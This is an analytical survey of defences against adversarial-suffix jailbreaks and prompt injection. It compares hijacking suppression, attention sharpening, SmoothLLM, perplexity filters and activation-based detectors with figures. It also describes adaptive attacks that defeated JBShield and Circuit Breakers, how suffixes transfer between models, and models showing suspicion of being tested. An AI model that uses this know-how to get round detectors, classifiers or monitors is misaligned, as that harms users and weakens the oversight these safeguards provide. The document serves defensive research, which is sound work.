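Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding about adversarial suffixes to build a defence they call hijacking suppression. In their knockout experiment, they blocked the link from the suffix to the closing template tokens. But a working defence has to run without information on whether a message contains a suffix or where it begins, so hijacking suppression treats all of the user's words alike.

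This defence ranks every contribution that the user's tokens make to the closing template tokens, in every head and layer, by attention weight and selects the top 1%. While the model writes its reply, the defence multiplies the selected contributions by 0.1. With a 35-token message, five template tokens and 200 heads in total, it shrinks 350 of the 35,000 contributions. It needs no training, and it does the same to harmless messages.

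For each of three models, Ben-Tov and colleagues sampled 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. They also tested the models' ordinary ability with AlpacaEval and MMLU. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 harmless requests, and MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

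| Model | Attack success | With suppression | AlpacaEval | With suppression | MMLU | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The losses on AlpacaEval are about as large as the 1.5-point uncertainty in each figure. The starting rate of 60% comes from the mix of prompts and doesn't measure how often GCG works. In the same study, a suffix made for a single request worked on average on 35% of requests in the Qwen model and 2% in the Llama model. The table therefore shows the share of known attacks that the defence stops, which is between 61% and 84%.

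Unlike a knockout, suppression only shrinks what a token contributes and gives none of its weight to the other tokens. In the worked head, with an added token that scores 4, the push towards refusing is:

| Value of the added token | No defence | Knockout | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.32 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

If a suffix only took attention from other tokens, suppression would do nothing in that head. The large drop in attack success therefore suggests that suffixes also write something that works against refusal, which the knockout could not establish. This evidence is indirect because shrinking a contribution in an early layer also changes the template tokens' queries in later layers, and those queries may then match the request again. Holding the later attention weights fixed would show how much of the effect comes from this.

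The test covers only GCG suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that handwritten jailbreaks dominate the template tokens much less than GCG suffixes do, so the method may be less effective against them. They expect that a better way of choosing the 1% would preserve more of the model's ability, since a large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution.

### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues, who measured how much weight a harmful request loses during an attack, propose a defence called Attention Sharpening. Before the softmax, it divides the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by a number T below 1, called the temperature:

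new weight of token j = W × e^(score of j / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over the prompt's tokens

W is the total weight that the head gave to the prompt before the change. The prompt therefore keeps its total share, and only the division among its tokens changes. With T = 0.4, a token that scores one point higher than another gets 12 times the other's weight instead of 2.7 times.

Sharpening attention can help or harm, depending on how the attack gained attention weight. The next table shows the effect of T = 0.4 on the worked head for two attacks that do equal damage without sharpening. All the added tokens have a value of zero.

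| Added tokens | Instruction's weight | After sharpening | Push towards refusing | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with score 4 | 23.4% | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Twenty with score 1 | 23.5% | 81.7% | 0.32 | 0.88 |

Sharpening undoes the dilution caused by many low-scoring tokens, but it takes even more attention away from other tokens when a crafted token scores highest. If the hijacking claim is right and GCG suffixes work by scoring highest, sharpening should strengthen the hijack in the heads where they do.

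Hu and colleagues expect sharpening to help whether attention settles on the harmful request or on the attack text, so its success does little to support their account. The model should refuse in the first case and give an irrelevant answer in the second, but the classifier that judged the replies only decided whether they were harmful. The attention rate of the request would also distinguish the two cases, but Hu and colleagues report it for two older defences and not for their own.

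The three defences were compared on jailbreak prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had already succeeded against each of four models, so the success rate without a defence is 100%. The last row is the average AlpacaEval score.

| | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, attack success | 75% | 76% | 64% | 100% |
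| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | 53% | 64% | 26% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | 47% | 28% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemma2-9B, attack success | 28% | 25% | 17% | 100% |
| Average attack success | 51% | 48% | 29% | 100% |
| Average answer quality | 80.7% | 82.9% | 66.1% | 83.2% |

About half of the attacks still worked under Attention Sharpening. Token Highlighter, which uses gradients to find the tokens that most encourage compliance and then shrinks their starting vectors, did slightly better on both averages. However, it needs an extra forward and backward pass through the model and enough memory to store the gradients, while Attention Sharpening adds no computing time or memory.

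### Altering or filtering the input

SmoothLLM, the other older defence, makes several copies of the user's message, changes parts of each at random, runs the model on every copy and combines the replies. A crafted suffix depends on its exact tokens, so small changes tend to break it, while an ordinary question usually remains understandable. In the comparison above, SmoothLLM ran 20 copies of each message, which multiplies the computation by 20.

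SmoothLLM's 17-point loss in answer quality may be larger than a fair comparison would show. Hu and colleagues meant to set each rival defence so that attacks succeeded about as often as under their own. They tested SmoothLLM with 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the input changed, but even at 12.5%, attacks succeeded only 29% of the time, compared with 51% under sharpening. A milder setting might have matched the 51% and reduced quality less.

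Researchers found that as they strengthened either SmoothLLM or Token Highlighter, GCG attacks succeeded less often and the harmful request regained attention weight. They concluded that both defences work partly by restoring attention. But random changes to a suffix also destroy its tokens' other effects, including anything they added to the model's activations along the refusal direction. The attention weight would therefore recover whether or not that recovery caused the refusals to return.

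A perplexity filter leaves the text alone and rejects messages that a language model finds too improbable. Perplexity is:

perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the filter's model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token in a 40-token request has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Adding a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000 raises it to about 126. A filter can therefore catch gibberish suffixes without access to the protected model.

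A perplexity filter has much less to detect in readable attacks, because a role-play prompt, an invented conversation or an instruction planted in an email can be as probable as any other text. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), perplexity filters and SmoothLLM both depend on features of unnatural text, so attackers can avoid them by writing fluently. Hijacking suppression inspects attention rather than spelling or grammar, but it has the same limit if fluent attacks hijack attention less.

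### Detectors that read internal activity

Harm signals often survive a successful jailbreak, so a detector can look for them in the model's internal activity. Yin and colleagues built one that reads each attention head's output at the end of the user's input. They measure how strongly each output pushes towards refusing and standardise the result against harmless inputs, as they did for the contributions of single tokens.

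The detector keeps only the components whose readings on harmful and harmless inputs overlap by less than 30%. It averages the largest of their standardised readings and flags the input if the average exceeds a threshold. Using only the largest readings protects the score from heads that an attack has weakened. For example, if five heads each have a reading of 3 on a harmful request and an attack lowers two of them to −1.5, the average of all five falls from 3 to 1.2, but the average of the largest three stays at 3.

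Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no gradient updates. It does need labelled examples, which they used to choose the threshold and the number of readings to average for each model. They say a small subset of the components is usually enough. This is true for the largest Gemma model, where the detector averages 38 of 952 candidates. For Llama-3-8B it averages 875 of 1,055, so dropping the low readings can make only a small difference.

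To evaluate it, they used ten public collections of harmful and harmless inputs, three of which contain jailbreaks. They report F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each score is the average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the harmless class. On Llama-3-8B, the detector averaged 0.888 over the ten collections, while counting the model's own refusals gave 0.797. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, separate models trained as safety classifiers, scored 0.880 and 0.877. With other chat models, the detector's scores ranged from 0.752, for Llama-2-7B, to 0.860.

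The average weights each collection by its size, and SALAD-Bench accounts for 39% of the inputs. The low averages of Meta's classifiers, LlamaGuard 3 (0.599) and LlamaGuard 4 (0.666), are due in large part to this collection, on which they scored 0.455 and 0.664. Both exceeded 0.95 on a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The detector's lead over WildGuard is also too small to rank the two, and WildGuard scored higher (0.922 against 0.891) on the collection that includes GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On that collection, Llama-2-7B's own refusals also scored higher (0.832) than the detector built on them (0.797).

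WildGuard's score on that collection also counts against Derya and Sunar's claim that classifiers of this kind are blind to meaningless suffixes because they learn from the surface of the text. A GCG attack leaves the harmful request unchanged, so a classifier can ignore the suffix and still recognise the request.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity needs few extra resources because it uses the same pass that processes the user's message. A separate guard model must be loaded into memory alongside the chat model. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical extra memory for detectors built on language models at around 10,000 megabytes.

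### Detecting jailbreaks from attention to the system prompt

Attention Tracker detects planted instructions by measuring how much attention a few heads give to the original instruction. Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, apply a similar idea to jailbreaks, but read the attention of a small second model instead of the one that answers the user. The small model receives a system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, to refuse attempts to override its instructions, or both, followed by the user's message, and generates one token.

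The detector records how much attention weight that token gives to each token of the system prompt, in every head of the last layer. A 20-token system prompt and 32 heads give 640 numbers. The detector rescales the numbers within each head and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Siska and Sankaran trained the classifier on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts.

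They tested it on 269 jailbreaks collected from the internet, 577 new ones that a group of language model agents produced by varying the known types, and 2,000 ordinary questions as harmless inputs. They set each detector's threshold so that precision exceeded 0.99, because a product must not block many legitimate users.

| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
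| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Classifier on OpenAI text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 before safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 after safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With precision close to 1, an F1 of 0.86 means the detector caught about three quarters of the jailbreaks, and 0.62 means it caught fewer than half. Its main advantage over the classifier on text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a message as a vector, is that it did not get worse on new jailbreaks. Siska and Sankaran describe it as equal to or better than GPT-4 as a detector, but that is true only of the version without safety training on the new jailbreaks. The small model takes much less compute to run, with about 1/800 of GPT-4's parameters by their estimate.

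A precision of 0.99 depends on how common jailbreaks are. The test had about one known jailbreak for every seven harmless questions, and reaching 0.99 allowed at most two false alarms among the 2,000 harmless questions. If the true false alarm rate is two in 2,000 and a service receives a million messages, 1,000 of them jailbreaks, the detector would catch about 760 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so most of its alarms would be false.

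The harmless questions also differ from the jailbreaks in length as well as intent. One harmless question that Siska and Sankaran print is nine words about an actress, while their example of a jailbreak is a flattering paragraph of about 100 words asking for web-scraping tips, which many people would not consider harmful. A longer message reduces the attention weight on the system prompt, whatever the message contains. Rescaling within each head should cancel any loss that the system prompt's tokens share equally, because it keeps only the pattern across them. But length can also change that pattern, through position and through the query in the last layer. Long harmless messages would be a better control.

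The results do not show that the jailbreaks hijacked the small model's attention. Phi-2, which gave the better detector, has had no safety training, so it has no learned refusals for a jailbreak to override. The classifier could be detecting a general difference in how the model processes manipulative text. That difference can be useful for detection whether or not lost attention is why jailbreaks work on other models.

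### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks built against an undefended model, and the results show how the defence handles those old attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for inputs that defeat it and the model together, so researchers also run adaptive tests, in which the attack takes the defence into account.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test hijacking suppression against attacks designed to defeat it, and all 1,500 prompts in each test came from attacks on the unmodified models. The attacks in the ten collections behind Yin and colleagues' 0.888 were also not designed to evade their detector. Siska and Sankaran's test on 577 new jailbreaks measures whether their detector generalises to unfamiliar attacks, not whether it withstands an attacker who targets it.

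Hu and colleagues tested Attention Sharpening adaptively, by running the GCG search directly against the sharpened models. Averaged over four models, the attack succeeded 42% of the time without the defence, 34% at a temperature of T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Nearly all the improvement was in the models that GCG defeats most easily. At T = 0.2, the success rate fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B, which already resisted most attacks. The lowest temperature also reduced the quality of ordinary answers.

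Even these reductions may overstate the protection. GCG uses gradients to choose its tokens, and dividing by T = 0.2 multiplies every score by five, which may bring back the tiny gradients that dividing by √d_k was meant to prevent. The search may therefore have failed because the gradients were too small to guide it, even if suffixes that defeat the sharpened model exist. Hu and colleagues used the standard search and reported no adaptive test using another kind of attack.

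Passing an adaptive test also doesn't show that a defence will withstand a stronger attack. A defence called JBShield, for example, checks a model's internal vectors for two signals, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking. Its developers reported that even GCG attacks modified to weaken the detection had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar built a stronger adaptive attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. Against the full system, which also tries to repair the model's response after detecting an attack, the attack's success rate reached 30.7%. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did not remove the weakness.

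Other defences that work on internal activity have fared similarly. Derya and Sunar cite Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed several leading detectors of this type, and Schwinn and Geisler, who reached a 100% success rate against two released models trained with Circuit Breakers. Schwinn and Geisler's attack edits the input vectors directly, which someone typing text cannot do, so the result overstates the risk from ordinary users.

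These outcomes show that a defence's near-perfect score on existing attacks is a poor predictor of its success against an attacker who adapts. They are not direct evidence about AttentionDefense or the detector of Yin and colleagues, which read different quantities. However, the harm signals that Yin and colleagues found survived attacks that were not designed to remove them.

Du and colleagues' TrapSuffix fine-tunes a model so that an attacker's search for suffixes tends either to stall on decoys planted by the developers or to end in a suffix containing a recognisable fingerprint. It doesn't read attention weights, adds no computing time when the model runs and needs about 16 megabytes of extra memory. Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% and say they traced 87.9% of attacks on average. They also say the defence works even when the attacker knows the decoys.

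Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement for JBShield. It measures how closely a model's internal vectors align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, and flags inputs whose overall pattern resembles neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. It separated their attack on JBShield from other inputs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). When they attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. JBShield did much worse under their attack, but the 7% figure comes from the team that designed the defence, as JBShield's 0% did.

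## How far the findings reach

The experiments on attention heads used open-weight models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Most people use larger models that companies run on their own servers, behind several kinds of filter. Outside researchers cannot see the attention weights of these larger models, so they can only gather indirect evidence that suffixes hijack attention in them.

### What each level of access allows

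A researcher with a model's weights can run the model on their own machine and record every query, key, value and attention weight. They can also change these and see how the reply is affected, as in the knockout and patching experiments.

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply. An outside researcher can then measure how much added text lowers the chance that a reply opens with "I cannot", even if the model still refuses. If a service returns only the reply, the researcher can only send many requests and count the refusals.

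An outsider cannot tell from a model's probabilities or replies what caused a change in them. In the worked head, an added token with a score of 4 and a value of zero lowers the push towards refusing from 0.88 to 0.32, and so does a token with a score of 1 and a value of (−6.1, 0). The first token takes 63.6% of the weight and leaves the safety instruction with 23.4%, while the second takes only 8% and leaves the instruction with 59.2%. If the later layers respond only to the push, the model refuses equally often in both cases.

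A company can examine the inside of its own closed model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic uses interpretability research, which studies activity inside a model, to help predict how its newest models will behave. But the jailbreak and prompt injection figures below are all success rates, which an outsider could in principle have measured with enough attempts.

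### Whether suffixes carry over

Outsiders can also make a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, reported that some of their suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they could measure attention only in the open models. Both closed models are now several generations old.

Ball and colleagues studied why suffixes transfer, using four open chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the replies and agreed with human judges 98.65% of the time.

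They compared three measurements at the end of the user's input: how strongly the request alone lines up with the refusal direction, how far the suffix lowers that alignment (which they call the suffix push), and how far the suffix moves the vector in all other directions. The table shows how the odds of a successful jailbreak change when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

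| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request lines up more with refusal | × 0.28 | × 0.008 | × 0.25 | × 0.84 (not significant) |
| Suffix pushes further from refusal | × 21 | × 31 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Suffix moves the vector further in other directions | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 |
| Variation that the measurements explain | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

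The push away from refusal raised the odds of a jailbreak in every model, while movement in other directions raised them in two models and lowered them in two. How similar in meaning the request a suffix was made for was to the request it was tried on explained at most 5% of the variation. The measurements explained least in Llama 3.2, the newest of the three Llama-based models and one of the harder ones to jailbreak, so they may leave out much of what matters in better-protected models.

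These are correlations, and an experiment that changed the requests gave weaker results. Ball and colleagues had a model rephrase each request ten times. Versions that lined up more with refusal tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, and a larger push again raised the odds, by a factor of 3.8. Suffixes made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2, too rarely to show any pattern. If this held generally, suffixes from weakly protected open models would seldom work on a well-protected commercial one. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

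Ball and colleagues measured the residual stream, not attention, so a suffix could move two models away from refusal in different ways. Each model has its own matrices, so the same token gets different keys and values. Suppose an added token with a score of 4 and a value of (−1, 0) changes the push of the head in the worked example to −0.32. If a similar head in another model gives that token a score of −1, the token gets 1.2% of the weight and the push is 0.86. The second model's tokenizer may also split the suffix into different tokens.

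Surprisingly, suffixes crafted for one model can also work on another. Ball and colleagues cite one explanation from image recognition, where separately trained models tend to learn similar fragile features, so an input that exploits such a feature in one model can exploit it in another. In a chat model, that feature could be a way of matching queries with keys, or it could equally lie in the feed-forward layers.

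### How rarely attacks succeed

Many jailbreaks fail even on open models. Yin and colleagues filtered about 10,000 attacks on each model, keeping only those that turned a refusal into compliance. They kept 3.8% for Llama-2-7B, 1.8% for Llama-3-8B and 0.4% for Llama-3-70B, which left only 40 pairs of plain and attacked requests for Llama-3-70B.

Attacks succeeded less often on the 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that results from small models overstate how easily larger ones can be attacked. Results from the same model give the hijacking account some support, because the heads that attacks weakened were again in the early layers. But this evidence comes from 40 pairs produced by the few attacks that worked, and stronger attacks may affect the model differently. Yin and colleagues call the result preliminary and suggest that later studies use stronger attacks or methods that do not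 need successful ones.

A yield per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can achieve, since an attacker who can try a hundred prompts needs only one to work. The yield is not an overall rate of harmful replies, because the filter removed any request that the model answered without an attack.

### Planted instructions in 2026 models

The most detailed recent figures concern prompt injection. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's July comparison of how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

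| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures and its own models lead the table, but the test comes from an outside security firm, Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

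Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length first. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's added safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have passed 98% by the 20th. Attacks must therefore fail nearly every time in some cases and succeed early in others.

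The same model blocked every attack in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. Attention could be part of the reason, since the planted words compete for attention with different text in a coding task than on a screen full of text. The two settings also differ in what the attacker can plant, what actions the model can take, and probably how Anthropic trained for them.

Browser assistants have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in May 2026 planted instructions hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts with reasoning on and safeguards off, and in 0.5% with safeguards on. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and attackers will not limit themselves to those scenarios. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection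 may never be fully solved.

Public competitions draw on more attackers than one company's test team. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition that tested attacks using instructions planted in emails, documents and code. The organisers, from Gray Swan, wrote the paper with staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart.

### Jailbreaks of 2026 models

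Outside researchers have also attacked closed models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and rechecked every apparent success. Even a 1% failure rate on that set would mean about 78 harmful requests answered.

Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessors on some measures. As a coding or computer-use agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

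Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that some harmlessness scores fell, but suspects that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in both versions' outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

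Written safety instructions still help a current model. Anthropic found in July that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains such instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Taking attention away from those instructions could therefore weaken the model's caution, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on attention at the start of the reply.

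These success rates don't identify the mechanism behind a model's resistance. A model might resist a suffix because its attention heads give the suffix little weight, because the refusal signal comes from many heads, or because further training taught it to refuse after a compliant opening. Any of these would lower the success rate in the same way. The cause is just as unclear when a model fails to resist, particularly when it mistakes an ordinary-looking planted instruction for one from its user.

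### A second model that has to be fooled

Fable and Mythos show how much protection can come from outside the chat model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and only Fable, the version available to everyone, has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Given the same prompt, a suffix would have the same effect on attention in both, so a difference in the help users receive would come from the added safeguards.

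In Fable 5.2, classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Opus 4.8 handles the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 handles the biology ones. A harmful request that a classifier catches therefore goes to an older model with different weights, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests.

A safety classifier may also be a transformer, with its own attention heads that crafted text might hijack. But suffixes often fail to transfer between models, and for the same reason, a suffix made to score highly in the chat model's heads can't be expected to do so in the classifier's. An output classifier that reads only the reply never receives the suffix, so the suffix can't take attention there.

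The combined protection of the chat model and the classifier depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose a suffix gets a harmful reply from the chat model on 10% of requests and the classifier misses 5% of all requests. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of requests get through, but if the chat model also fails on every request the classifier misses, 5% get through. Similar training data could make shared failures more common than chance would predict, and attack success rates measured on each model separately would not reveal this.

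Classifiers also block legitimate work. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the drop is an improvement only if that claim holds. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms.

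Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes another safeguard, in which Claude writes a short, hidden assessment of the conversation after it replies. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The system only flags conversations for later review, and Anthropic says it may miss harm when users deliberately try to get around it.

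A model assesses its own reply with the same weights that produced it, so an adversarial suffix that hijacked its attention once might do so again. But the assessment comes after the finished reply, and the model's queries may then match the harmful text it has just produced. A high catch rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show whether self-assessment withstands these suffixes, because few of those conversations are likely to contain them.

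### When the model reasons first

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the answer may begin thousands of tokens after the closing template tokens. Any refusal signal at those template tokens has to reach the answer through attention, where it competes with the reasoning.

Under the softmax formula, reasoning before the answer can help or harm. Suppose the head from the worked example is applied at the start of the answer, after 1,000 reasoning tokens that each have a score of 0 and a value of zero. The push towards refusing falls from 0.88 to 0.03. If 50 of those tokens instead restate the harmful request, with a score of 2 and a value of (1, 0), the push is 0.29. If those 50 tokens argue for going ahead, with the same score and a value of (−1, 0), the push is −0.25. Reasoning therefore dilutes attention to the original request, but it can also repeat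 the request's meaning closer to the answer or carry an attacker's framing forward.

Results on reasoning and safety differ between harmful requests and planted instructions. The three safest of the 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reason at length, but their training also differs from that of the other models. Against planted instructions in a browser, Opus 4.8 with safeguards did slightly worse with reasoning on (0.5% of attacks succeeded) than with it off (none did). This comparison is cleaner because it uses one model, but the gap is small, and the test did not measure where the model's attention went.
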